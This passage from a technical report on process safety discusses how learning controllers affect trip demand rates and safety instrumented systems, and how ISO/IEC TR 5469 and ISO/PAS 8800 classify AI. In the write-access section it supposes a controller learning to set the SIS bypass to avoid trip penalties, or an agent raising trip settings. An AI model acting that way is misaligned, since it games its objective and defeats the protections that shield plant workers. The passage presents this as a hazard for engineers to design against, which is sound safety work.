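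However, all three trips came from the level in the stripper, a vessel downstream of the reactor, whereas the basic loops had tripped on reactor pressure. The models had reduced demands on one safety function and created demands on another. In one episode, the disturbance would have settled without any action, but the model made five changes, including a 25% cut in production, and drained the stripper until it tripped. Each change had passed a check that simulated the next six hours, but the changes together took more than twelve hours to cause the trip.

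The simulation also favoured the models by giving them information that no real plant could supply. Their forecasts started from the exact state of the plant and included the disturbance in progress. The model and the check used the same simulator, so an error in it would have affected both.

Even if a controller handles upsets well, the company may use the improvement to run closer to the limit. The automation supplier ABB promotes predictive control partly because less variation allows set points nearer to performance boundaries. In Alhazmi's tests, full conventional control reached slightly higher peak pressures than the main language model and made about 12% more product. It did not cause a trip, but the tests used disturbances it could correct, unlike the loss of flow from a failing pump.

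Records from real plants would be better evidence, but the Fadhili results did not include trip counts. Until operators publish trip counts from before and after installing a learning controller, a LOPA should not take credit for a lower demand rate.

### Operating states outside the design basis

Engineers choose a trip's setting and response time, and the size of a relief valve, for a stated range of operating conditions called the design basis. A controller searching for a better operating point can move the process outside this range without crossing any single limit.

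Suppose the heater's tube metal normally runs at 450°C, fails at about 600°C and heats up by 10°C a minute once the flow stops. The metal then takes about 15 minutes to fail, so a trip with a ten-minute delay acts in time. Suppose a learning controller then increases profit by firing 25% harder, which raises the normal metal temperature to 520°C. If the flow stops, the metal now heats up by 12.5°C a minute and reaches 600°C in 6.4 minutes. The trip acts nearly four minutes too late, even though the firing rate and the metal temperature may each be within their permitted ranges. A relief valve could also prove too small, because 25% more heat boils off roughly 25% more liquid.

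These are systematic failures, so a second channel with the same settings would not help. Engineers have to turn the design basis into limits on combinations of conditions, and widen those limits only after a new hazard study. Ordinary control systems give little help because, according to *Pushing Process Limits Without Compromising Safety*, they were not designed to track boundaries other than alarms.

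*Safety-centered process control design based on dynamic safe set* (Venkidasalapathy, Kravaris and Mannan, 2019) gives a way to calculate such a boundary. Its safe set contains every state from which the controlled process will stay within its safety limits, for any disturbance up to a chosen size. The safety margin is the distance from the operating point to the edge of the set. In a simulated exothermic reactor, the controller's settings strongly affected this margin. The mathematics assumes a linear process and covers only disturbances that someone has modelled, so a real plant would need some extra margin.

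A trip also puts the plant into a state that may never have occurred in the controller's training. When the heater's flame goes out, the outlet temperature falls, and a controller that receives no signal of the trip may open the fuel control valve fully. If it does, too much fuel enters the heater when operators reset the trip. *On Integration of Feedback Control and Safety Systems (2018)* describes a simulated pressurised drum whose controller worked better when its tuning changed with the state of the safety system. On the heater, the SIS can signal to the BPCS that it has tripped, and the BPCS can then hold the fuel valve in its start-up position regardless of the model's output.

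### Shared sensors, valves and utilities

The rules on sharing devices still apply, but a learning controller can bring back sharing that the original designers had avoided.

A data specialist choosing inputs for the heater's model may add the BPCS's copy of the trip's flow reading because it improves the predictions. The isolator on that signal blocks only electrical faults, not incorrect readings. If the SIS transmitter later sticks at a high value, the controller may reduce the flow, and the trip will not detect the low flow because it relies on the same transmitter. To prevent this, engineers need to review the model's list of inputs as they would a wiring change, and exclude SIS transmitters unless an analysis supports their use.

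In a real plant, a learning controller may also move a valve far more often than people did and wear it out sooner. If a trip relies on that valve, the valve may not close even when the interlock logic is correct. *OperAItor (2026)* tests language-model agents operating a simulated chemical plant protected by eleven interlocks, whose logic runs independently of the agents. The test distinguishes between a correct protective decision and its successful execution by the equipment.

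Control and safety equipment may also share electrical power, instrument air or cooling for the equipment room. Adding a computer to run the model increases the load on some of these. Designers can choose shut-off valves that spring closed when air or power fails, but a process that is safe only while it is actively controlled needs backup supplies.

### Write access

A logic solver in its own locked cabinet is not isolated if another computer can reprogram it. In 2017, for example, intruders reached the separate safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through the plant's networks.

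A learning controller could do harm through the same connections even without an intruder. If its training score penalises trips, and its simulator includes the bypass switch but not burst tubes, training will favour setting the bypass. An agent with an engineer's login might also raise a trip setting because someone asked it to stop nuisance shutdowns.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) should reject changes from the learning controller, whatever account the controller uses. A key switch on the logic solver can block reprogramming unless a person is present, and engineers can keep the SIS workstation off the network where the model runs. Kenexis explains that since 2016, clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the SIS that covers deliberate attacks on its hardware and programs. That assessment should include the learning controller's computers, accounts and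 supplier connections.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other government agencies, recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system lasting inbound access. This works well for an advisory model, but a model with direct control has to write some values. The BPCS should therefore keep a list of the values the model may write and reject writes to any others.

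### Shared knowledge

Control and safety systems that share no equipment can still contain the same mistake if both are based on the same model or data.

A learning controller can indirectly shift alarm limits. Suppose a company recalculates the limits every few months from recent operating data to avoid nuisance alarms. As the controller moves the heater closer to its trip, the alarm limit moves with it, and operators lose response time. Machine learning can also affect test intervals. If a model trained on maintenance records predicts that the shut-off valves are healthy, and the company extends the test interval from one year to two, the trip's PFD doubles. The prediction may be wrong because the records contain too few seized valves for the model to recognise one.

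Engineers are also starting to generate control and safety logic with language models. *Spec2Control* (2025) produces control logic from written requirements. *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz, 2026) generates cause-and-effect logic, which states what the plant should do when a fault appears. It uses a single database of the plant's structure, faults and remedies. This should make documents more consistent, but if the database omits a way for the heater to lose flow, everything generated from it may omit that fault too.

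Such programs also contain errors. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested generated programs on simulated machinery, and GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones. Newer models will probably do better, but independence depends on whether the remaining errors in the control program and the safety program coincide.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

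Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. About two thirds of the three-program combinations never failed, so the remaining third averaged more than 400 failures each, which is no better than a single program.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found much the same with twelve models and 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. The problems came from programming contests and had precise specifications. Plant documents are often vaguer, which leaves more room for models to misread them in the same way.

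Generating the safety logic with a different model from the one that wrote the control program helps somewhat, but a company cannot treat the result as independent. Using separate sources of information is more useful. A process engineer can derive the heater's trip setting from the tube manufacturer's data, without seeing the controller's model, and write the test cases before anyone generates code. If the generated logic then fails a test, the control program may contain the same error.

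### Operators and the alarm layer

If a LOPA credits an operator's response to an alarm with a PFD of 0.1, it assumes the operator stops nine upsets in ten before they reach the trip. An operator who has not run the heater by hand for a year may do much worse. If the true PFD rises to 0.5, five times as many upsets reach the trip, however well the equipment is separated.

CISA warns that relying heavily on AI can erode operators' manual skills and lead them to miss safety information that the AI has missed. It also warns that false alarms from AI tools can distract people, and that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice them. These warnings are plausible, but the guidance does not quantify the loss of skill, so a company has to measure it on its own site.

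A plant can test how well operators respond to alarms by giving them unannounced upsets on a training simulator and recording how many they diagnose and correct in the available time. Regular periods of manual control let them practice. The alarm should come from a sensor and a calculation that the learning controller does not use, so that operators have something to check the controller against. If they still respond poorly, the analyst should reduce or remove the credit for the alarm in the layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

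### Counting demands

To check the demand rate assumed in a LOPA, a company should count every time the process crosses a trip setting, even if the trip was bypassed or failed to act. It should exclude shutdowns caused by a fault in the trip itself. It should also record the cause of each demand and which version of the controller was running.

Monitoring a single trip function is a slow way to detect a rise in its demand rate. If the true rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.8 a year, there is still a 45% chance of no demand in the first year, and the company would need nearly four years without a demand to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence. However, two demands within one year would be strong evidence of a change, since at 0.1 a year this would happen in only about one year in 200.

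Counting demands across all the affected trips shows sooner whether demand rates have risen. If a learning controller affects 20 trips, each with an assumed rate of 0.1 demands a year, the company should expect 2 demands a year in total. If every rate had risen to 0.8, it would see about 16. Engineers can also track how close the process comes to each trip setting and how often the supervisor intervenes, because both can change months before the first demand. The company should decide beforehand how many demands will make it restore the old operating limits or revise the layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

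### Retraining as a plant change

If a company treats retraining a model like an ordinary loop adjustment, with no formal change procedure, the retraining can alter the demand rate, the operating range and the inputs without anyone reviewing the trips. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. The warning concerns models in safety functions, but it applies equally to a controller whose demand rate appears in a LOPA.

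A full hazard study for every retraining would be excessive, especially if the company retrains every few weeks. A shorter procedure would be reasonable when the inputs, outputs, training objective and operating limits stay the same. Engineers would run the old and new versions on a fixed set of simulated upsets, including those each trip is meant to protect against, and compare how close the process comes to the trip settings. They would then run the new version in advisory mode for a time and keep the old one ready to restore. The people responsible for the SIS would need to review any change to the inputs, outputs, objective or limits.

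A model that learns continuously in service does not fit this procedure, because there is no set point at which to compare versions. The company can instead let a copy of the model learn and release a frozen version of it at intervals.

CISA notes that a model can become less accurate when a production process changes. If the refinery buys a new feedstock for the heater or replaces the pump, the change procedure should therefore require conventional control until someone has checked that the learning controller is still valid.

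## How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI in and around safety functions

A learning controller can change how often a safety instrumented system (SIS) has to act without altering any part of the SIS. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a category for this, and others for AI inside a safety function and AI that helps to write one. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence prepared the report. Egawa and Mariani explained in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022) that the subcommittee worked with a task force from the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508. ISO and IEC published the report in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted it unchanged.

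TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information and sets no requirements, but it may still be influential. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that courts and other outside organisations use IEC documents to judge what the profession considers good practice, even when the documents contain no requirements. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, a seminar for safety engineers, expect certification bodies to ask for technical reports in practice.

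ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. On the fired heater, these could be a trip that acts on a neural network's estimate, an ordinary trip that protects the heater while a learning controller runs it, and a language model that drafts the trip's program. TR 5469 offers no method for AI that makes a process inherently safer, for example by helping engineers choose a less hazardous design.

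### Usage levels and technology classes

The usage level depends on the AI's role in relation to the safety function. The definitions below paraphrase clause 6.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, which can make automatic decisions using the AI |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system, which cannot make automatic decisions using the AI |
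| B1 | Helps people develop a safety function that can make automatic decisions, but does not run in service |
| B2 | Helps people develop a safety function that cannot make automatic decisions, and does not run in service |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour |

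The technology class depends on whether known methods can establish the AI's safety properties. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can establish the safety properties that the application needs. In class III, the standards are not enough and no known additional methods can establish those properties.

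The same kind of software can fall into different classes. Suppose a formula with four coefficients estimates the heater's tube temperature. If engineers can check each coefficient against a heat-transfer calculation, the formula can be class I even though a computer fitted the coefficients to data. A neural network with a million parameters is usually class II or III because engineers can't check each parameter this way. But the library that multiplies the network's numbers is ordinary software and can be class I, so one component may contain elements of several classes.

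The subcommittee combines the levels and classes in a table, which reduces to this:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Use existing standards | Use existing standards and add requirements for the remaining gaps | No adequate methods known in January 2024 |
| D | Use existing standards | Use existing standards | Use existing standards |

At level D the class makes no difference, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. The table's entries are the same at the other five levels. A developer of class II technology has to use the later clauses to work out suitable requirements for each level, so the table does not show how much less evidence a diagnostic needs than a trip. The subcommittee presents the scheme as an example, and other schemes are possible.

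### Five cases on the fired heater

TR 5469 has no worked example from a process plant, so the following classifications apply its definitions to the heater.

| Case | Usage level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning controller with a separate SIS | C | It can change the demand rate |
| The same controller, fully segregated | D | No permitted action can affect the trip or the demands on it |
| Learned temperature estimate that feeds a trip | A1 | The estimate determines whether the valves close |
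| Learned valve diagnostic inside the SIS | A2 | It reports faults but does not operate the trip |
| Language model that drafts trip logic | B1 | It works only during development, but the trip acts automatically |

**Learning controller with a separate SIS.** This is level C, for which the subcommittee's own example is a changed demand rate.

The class is harder to determine. If the controller is a large neural network and nobody can show how often it will cause a demand, it appears to be class III, for which the table lists no adequate method. A literal reading would exclude controllers like the one at Yokkaichi, even though conventional protection for AI-controlled equipment is one of the document's three subjects.

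A company can make a case for class II by showing that the controller cannot create more demands, or more severe ones, than the SIS can handle. It does not need to prove that every output is good. Engineers can assume the worst commands the controller could send, enforce limits outside the model, and design the trip for the resulting demand rate. Clause 9.3.6 describes a similar approach for models that are hard to test, in which a design change can separate the risks from the model and so move it to level C.

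Fully segregating the same controller from the trip by running them on separate computers is not enough for level D, because both still act on the same heater. The subcommittee gives a sandbox and a hypervisor as examples of segregation. These keep programs apart on a computer but do not stop a controller from reducing the flow through the tubes.

Level D is defensible if conventional logic keeps the flow and firing rate within a range regardless of the controller's output, the hazard study has already allowed for any sequence of operation within that range, and the controller cannot reach the SIS or the alarms. This claim depends on the limiting logic. If that logic runs in the basic process control system (BPCS), the usual cap on its credit applies, so the calculation must account for the logic sometimes failing. For a controller that moves the heater's fuel valve, level C is usually the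 more accurate classification.

Specialists can disagree about whether a system belongs in level C or D. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) chose level D for a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is being refuelled. A group of neural networks estimates the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model then predicts the concentration around the room and how uncertain each prediction is. Operators can use the forecast to act before the hydrogen reaches 4%, the lowest concentration that can burn. An independent emergency shutdown acts at 4%.

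The researchers' reason is that conventional logic carries out the shutdown, so a fault in the forecaster cannot disable it. However, the forecaster is meant to help operators avoid the shutdown and so reduce the demand rate, and a falsely reassuring forecast could increase it. The average error in concentration was about 1.8 percentage points, which is large compared with a limit of 4%. The test releases reached much higher concentrations, though, so the error near the limit may be smaller.

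Level C therefore seems to fit better. The choice matters because level D allows any technology class and lets the model keep learning in service, as Flehmig and colleagues note.

Suppose a neural network estimates the temperature of the hottest tube metal, where no sensor survives for long, and the SIS closes the fuel valves when the estimate exceeds 560°C. The comparison with 560°C is ordinary logic, but an estimate that is too low can keep the valves open when they should close, so the network is at level A1.

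The subcommittee reasons in the same way about a warehouse robot. A neural network turns camera images into a map of distances, and conventional software checks the map and stops the motors if something is too close. The network is at level A1 even though it never sends the stop command itself, and the subcommittee puts it in class II. The heater's network would belong in class II only if engineers could show that its error stays small when tubes overheat, and plant records contain few cases of overheating.

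The company could instead keep a conventional trip that achieves the full safety integrity level (SIL) and use the network's estimate only as an additional trigger for shutdown. Level C includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The network must have no way to delay or block the conventional trip, though it could still cause false trips.

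A machine-learning model inside the SIS might examine how a shut-off valve moves during a short test stroke and warn the maintenance team if the valve is starting to stick. This use is level A2, and the subcommittee gives diagnostics as its example of that level. It adds that the evaluation can change with the diagnostic's role, since some diagnostics are critical to safety and others contribute little.

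That role can become large. The heater's trip has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0044 with a yearly test. Suppose the company extends the test interval to five years because it expects the model to find 80% of the hidden faults almost immediately. The remaining 20% would give the same PFD. If the model finds only 30%, the PFD is 0.015, and the trip has dropped from SIL 2 to SIL 1 without any visible fault.

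If the model could close the valves by itself, it would move to level A1. If it ran on a maintenance computer outside the SIS and its only effect was on when people test the valves, level C would fit better.

A language model that drafts trip logic is not present when the heater runs, so it belongs at level B. B1 applies when the function developed with the AI makes decisions automatically. A trip closes valves without human approval, so the model is B1 even if an engineer approves every line of the draft. B2 would apply to a model that helps write a function that only displays advice.

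A large language model is probably class III if the company intends to trust its output, but the company does not have to trust it. The model's draft is an ordinary program, so engineers can review and test it under existing standards as if a colleague had written it, and the evidence then concerns the program rather than the model. This works only if the reviewers derive the expected behaviour from separate sources.

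### Controllers that keep learning in service

Footnotes to the classification table allow only offline learning at levels A1 to C, so training ends before the model goes into service. Only level D allows learning in service. A controller that can change the demand rate on the heater's trip should therefore run as a fixed version, even though it is outside the SIS.

Clause 8.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint is less strict. It calls for very careful consideration before using systems that change their own behaviour at levels A to C, which suggests that such use may sometimes be acceptable. The subcommittee does not reconcile the two passages. The footnote is the better guide for the heater, because a hazard study of the controller may not apply a few days later, after the controller has changed its own behaviour.

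A controller that learns by trial and error adds demands on the safety instrumented system. If it acts once a minute and tries a random move 1% of the time, it makes about 5,300 random moves a year. If one in 10,000 of these leads to a trip, the controller adds about 0.5 demands a year, five times the 0.1 that the original layer of protection analysis (LOPA) assumed. The subcommittee warns specifically about systems that control process parameters and explore at random without proper disconnection from the dangerous process.

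A fixed version has the opposite problem, because the plant changes around it. The subcommittee distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs no longer resemble the training data, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. On the heater, a replacement flow transmitter with a slightly different offset would cause data drift. Deposits inside the tubes would cause concept drift, because the same flow and firing rate would then produce hotter metal.

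The company therefore has to watch for drift and treat each retraining as a plant change. Annex A recommends planning for this during development, with a protocol that lists the events that can trigger a change and the response to each. A company that wants continuous learning has to justify level D instead, and its argument for segregation has to cover every version of the controller that learning might produce. That argument is plausible only if the external limits don't depend on any assumption about the model.

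### From desired properties to acceptance criteria

The subcommittee proposes the three-stage realization principle for technology that existing standards do not fully cover. The principle divides an AI system into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from data and human expertise, and the processing that produces outputs. In a neural network, the second stage is training.

At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, such as robustness to small changes in the input. They turn each property into specific questions, select methods to answer them, and set criteria for accepting the answers. An overall argument must then connect these criteria to a general standard of acceptable risk, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable.

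One desired property of the heater's learned temperature estimate might be that the network still works when operating conditions change. During data acquisition, engineers would check whether the records include fouled tubes, different feedstocks and low flow. During training, they would check that the network had not learned only the most common conditions. For the output stage, they might require that the estimate is never more than 15°C too low in a set of simulated overheating events. They would also have to explain why an error of 15°C still leaves enough time for the trip to act.

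TR 5469 leaves figures such as 15°C to the developer. In the robot example, the questions include how to measure the network's performance and when to stop testing. The suggested answers include performance measures for single pixels, whole images and complete data sets, along with test plans and predetermined stopping criteria, but no numerical limits. The principle therefore helps developers organise their evidence more than it helps an assessor decide whether it is sufficient.

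Ladkin has a more basic objection. In Ladkin's reading, the subcommittee treats AI as an oracle that receives a question and returns a prediction, whereas a controller sends commands that change the process and therefore its own next inputs. Ladkin's example is the NF-15B, a NASA research aircraft whose neural network adjusted the flight controls so that the pilot could still fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces.

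The passage Ladkin quotes describes AI as an algorithm that consults a model. The corresponding passage in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint describes a model and its parameters, so the objection does not fit that text exactly. Both versions mention prediction only as an example, as Ladkin acknowledges. But the objection still applies to the realization principle, because a note in clause 7.2 says that the diagram of the three stages omits feedback loops.

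The omission matters little for a learned estimate that feeds a trip until the trip acts, but it matters a great deal for a learning controller, because a small error can move the heater to a new state, where the next error may be larger. Testing the network on recorded inputs would not reveal this, so engineers have to test the controller and the heater together, at least in simulation.

### Three architectures around a learned component

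The subcommittee prefers a robust architecture to relying only on a better model. Clause 10.2 describes three architectures, which developers may use alone or together.

In the backup architecture, as in the Simplex arrangement, a monitor switches to a simpler function. The monitor can check whether the inputs resemble the training data, whether the outputs are within a known boundary, or whether the model's internal activity looks unusual. The backup can be a conventional controller or the removal of power.

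A trip suits this architecture because its backup is usually the safe state. If the heater's readings are unlike anything in the training data, the SIS can close the fuel valves instead of relying on the estimate. Myklebust and colleagues redraw the architecture for a safety instrumented function (SIF) in this way, with a backup that does little more than bring the process to a safe state. The difficulty is detecting when the model is wrong. The subcommittee warns that classifiers can fail silently, giving wrong outputs with high confidence. A monitor that relies on the model's own confidence would miss such a failure.

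The constrained-output architecture uses a supervisor with fixed bounds or barrier functions. On the heater, a model might adjust the low-flow trip point between 60 and 75 tonnes an hour according to the firing rate, while conventional logic always trips the heater below 60. The model could then shut the heater down earlier than the conventional logic would, but could not delay the shutdown. The conventional logic provides the full protection if 60 is safe at every permitted firing rate. Otherwise, safety at high firing rates still depends on the model.

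The subcommittee also notes that tight limits can make the learned component useless, because its behaviour then matches the limiter's. In a safety function, this is a reason to question whether the model is necessary.

The redundancy architecture combines the outputs of several learned components by vote. Developers can make the components more diverse by using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors or hardware. Clause 10.2.4 describes independently trained models as unlikely to make errors on the same test cases. The experiments on independently written programs, including programs written by AI models, give good reason to doubt this. Networks trained on records of the same heater would share any gap in those records.

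The subcommittee expects developers who rely on redundancy to show through testing and simulation that the networks have no common cause failures. Such tests can find shared errors but cannot prove that none exist.

An earlier draft, which Egawa and Mariani presented in November 2022, was more cautious. It reserved redundancy for cases in which developers had neither a safe backup nor known limits. The published text lists all three architectures as alternatives, any one of which may be sufficient. The draft's order is better for process plants, where a simple backup usually exists and voting between similar models is the hardest of the three to justify.

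### Which software techniques still work

IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, lists techniques for specifying, writing and checking safety software. Annex A of TR 5469 assesses whether each technique works for AI. The annex formally concerns class I elements, but many of its comments also show where the techniques would be hard to apply to a neural network.

The annex separates software that is the same in every application, such as mathematical libraries, from the trained model, which is specific to one use. Most techniques apply to the libraries without much change. Several also transfer to the model:

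- **Guaranteed maximum cycle time.** A safety program has to finish its calculation within a fixed time. A typical neural network performs the same number of operations for every input, so engineers can often establish this time more easily than for a program with many branches.
- **Probabilistic testing.** Engineers estimate a failure probability by running many representative cases. For AI, the annex adds that they should define the target probability and specify the test set systematically, including cases that could reveal unintended behaviour.
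- **Impact analysis.** Before changing the software, engineers work out what the change could affect. For a trained model, this includes checking whether the model still suits the conditions in which it operates.

Coding standards transfer poorly to machine learning. They restrict programming language features that often cause mistakes, such as pointers and recursion. Engineers can apply them to the program that runs the network, but the heater's temperature estimate depends mainly on learned parameters, and no coding rule can show that one of these is wrong.

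The annex also describes stateless design, in which an output depends only on the current inputs, as "not appropriate for AI technology elements", but gives no reason. This makes sense for models with memory, but many trained neural networks have none. If the heater's network uses only the current flow, firing rate and outlet temperature, it is stateless, which would make it easier to test.

For conventional software, engineers measure structural test coverage by checking whether their tests have executed every statement and branch. According to the annex, this measure also applies to the code that describes a model, but is less informative there. A network may contain no branches that depend on the heater's condition, so one test at normal load could execute all of its code without showing how it behaves at low flow. The annex therefore warns that adequate coverage of the possible inputs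 can be difficult to achieve.

### What the classification leaves open

The largest gap for a process plant is that TR 5469 does not link its levels and classes to SILs. A learned estimate is at level A1 whether the trip needs SIL 1 or SIL 3, although the permitted PFD differs by a factor of 100. Annex C sorts some methods for data and robustness into low, middle and high requirements, but does not match these grades to SILs either, so a company with a SIL 2 trip cannot tell whether the middle grade is enough.

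The boundary between classes II and III also leaves much to judgement. By definition, class II requires methods that can achieve the necessary risk reduction. But in the worked examples of a car and a warehouse robot, the subcommittee assigns class II because developers can identify available methods for each property, such as manual curation for the car's training data, without showing that those methods reduce the risk enough. Almost any neural network could qualify on that basis, while an assessor who asked for proof of a particular failure rate might put the same network in class III.

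Clause 10.2.5 makes the boundary between class II and class III even less clear. It mentions statistical evidence as part of the justification for both, although the classification table offers no adequate methods for class III at levels A1 to C. Because calling a model class II does not provide the missing evidence, a company should record why it chose a class and what evidence would change that choice.

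KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, noticed some of these weaknesses when it assessed the draft. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, KAN valued the material on AI-specific risks and ways to reduce them, but thought other concepts still needed critical discussion. Flehmig and colleagues describe the published document as an initial guide that leaves gaps without recommendations. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the specification meant to follow it, was still in development when they wrote.

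ISO/IEC TR 5469 says little about process plants. Both worked examples use cameras, and their questions about images and pixels do not apply directly to a few dozen slow, correlated measurements from a heater. A warehouse robot is also simpler to stop than a chemical process that needs continued cooling or controlled pressure release.

Myklebust and colleagues, who include a member of the team that maintains IEC 61511, expect AI to become part of a SIF only in rare cases. They see more immediate uses in engineering work, such as finding conflicting assumptions in past hazard studies and helping to classify equipment failures. For the rare cases, they add steps to the IEC 61511 life cycle. These steps, which existing functional safety standards do not cover, include a separate analysis of the hazards that AI introduces, data preparation, training, monitoring for drift and decisions about retraining.

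They also ask how to divide the subject between IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. A learned temperature estimate does not fit well into the usual division between manufacturer and plant. A supplier may design and train the network, but only the refinery has the records of its own heater and knows when the feedstock or the tubes have changed.

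## How ISO/PAS 8800 treats machine learning in road vehicles

Process plants seldom need a learned model inside a safety function, but carmakers often do. On the fired heater, comparing one flow reading with a fixed limit can show that the tubes are in danger. Detecting a person in the road takes far more data. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and engineers have not found a written rule that reliably picks out pedestrians in every posture, kind of clothing and light, so they train neural networks on labelled images.

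A moving car also has no instant safe state. A safety system can shut the heater down on doubtful evidence and lose only production, but a car takes seconds to stop, and braking hard for a pedestrian who is not there can cause a rear-end collision. The car's safety function therefore has to avoid false alarms as well as missed detections.

Carmakers still use simple limits where they can. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3 and contrasts it with a lane-keeping system. The lane-keeping system has a limit on steering force, which prevents violent swerves without having to recognise objects on the road, and it relies on an attentive driver to correct gentler errors. The Personal Pilot drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away, so it has to recognise danger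 by itself.

### Its place beside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less widespread agreement than a full International Standard, so ISO can issue it faster. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and concentrates on machine learning.

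ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault because the design does not perform well enough, for example when low sun blinds a camera.

Neither standard was enough for trained models. Under ISO 26262, engineers start from a given description of what the vehicle should do and look for deviations from it. Werling and colleagues point out that if the description does not mention potholes, the analysis will not produce a safety requirement about them. Engineers also have to resolve every error they find. That is impossible for a requirement such as detecting every pedestrian within 50 metres, because some new combination of light, weather and clothing will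 always make the detector miss someone.

| Problem | Example in pedestrian braking | Document |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in hardware or ordinary software | A memory error stops the brake command | ISO 26262 |
| Poor performance without a fault | The camera cannot see far enough in fog | ISO 21448 |
| An error in a trained model | The network misses children because few appeared in its training images | ISO/PAS 8800, together with the others where they apply |

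One AI system can fall under more than one document. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional program that prepares its inputs stays under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

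ISO/PAS 8800 adapts much of the general framework of ISO/IEC TR 5469 but leaves out its usage levels and technology classes. A carmaker instead asks only whether a safety requirement applies to the AI, either because the AI performs the function or because it safeguards another part of the vehicle.

### The method step by step

ISO decided that AI applications were too varied, and the technology was changing too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptable level of risk. Developers instead follow a set of activities and justify their choices in an argument specific to their project. The hazard analysis comes first, under the older standards, and produces a safety goal for the whole vehicle.

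Developers begin by turning that goal into AI safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they draw on the functional requirements, the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, the desired safety properties, the safety analyses and any weaknesses found in service. They also define the input space, the range of situations the model has to handle. For pedestrian detection, this would include people's heights and clothing, distances, weather and light. If the model cannot meet a requirement, developers have to change the surrounding system, for example by adding a sensor or ruling out driving in the rain.

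Datasets have their own life cycle. Developers analyse how gaps or errors in the data could cause harm, write requirements for each dataset, and then design and collect it. They verify that it meets the requirements, such as a minimum number of examples of children at night, and validate that it suits its purpose. They must also maintain it as traffic and vehicles change.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete example of this kind of work, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. They used a similar method from the University of York. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. The team kept separate data for training, for tests during development and for final verification, and the last set had no influence on training. The images also came from the simulator, which the team found to be a particular weakness for images without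 a pedestrian. A simulated street probably contains fewer of the odd objects that could trigger false braking than a real one.

Developers then choose the architecture and the development measures. ISO's August 2024 draft lists redundancy, training that makes a model less sensitive to disturbed inputs, calibration of the model's confidence, and detection of inputs unlike the training data. Developers also need grounds for trusting their training software, since an error there can make a model faulty without appearing in the vehicle's code.

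Verification starts with the model alone and continues with the AI system and the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues recommend combining statistical tests with methods for finding weak spots, such as adding noise to the inputs or using the model's gradients to find inputs that cause errors. Borg and colleagues also ran the whole braking system in simulation, because many safety violations do not show up in tests on stored images.

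When a test fails, the safety analysis has to establish how dangerous the error is, what caused it and how to fix it. Suppose the network fails to detect wheelchair users. The training images may have contained too few of them, or the requirements may have omitted them, in which case more training on the same data would not help. Developers can use techniques such as fault trees and hazard and operability studies, which chemical engineers already know from process plants.

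The assurance argument links all this evidence to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. It combines numerical targets with qualitative reasoning, because a good test score is weak evidence if the test data are unrepresentative. SMIRK was deliberately designed for a minimal range of conditions, yet its method requires 34 pieces of safety evidence.

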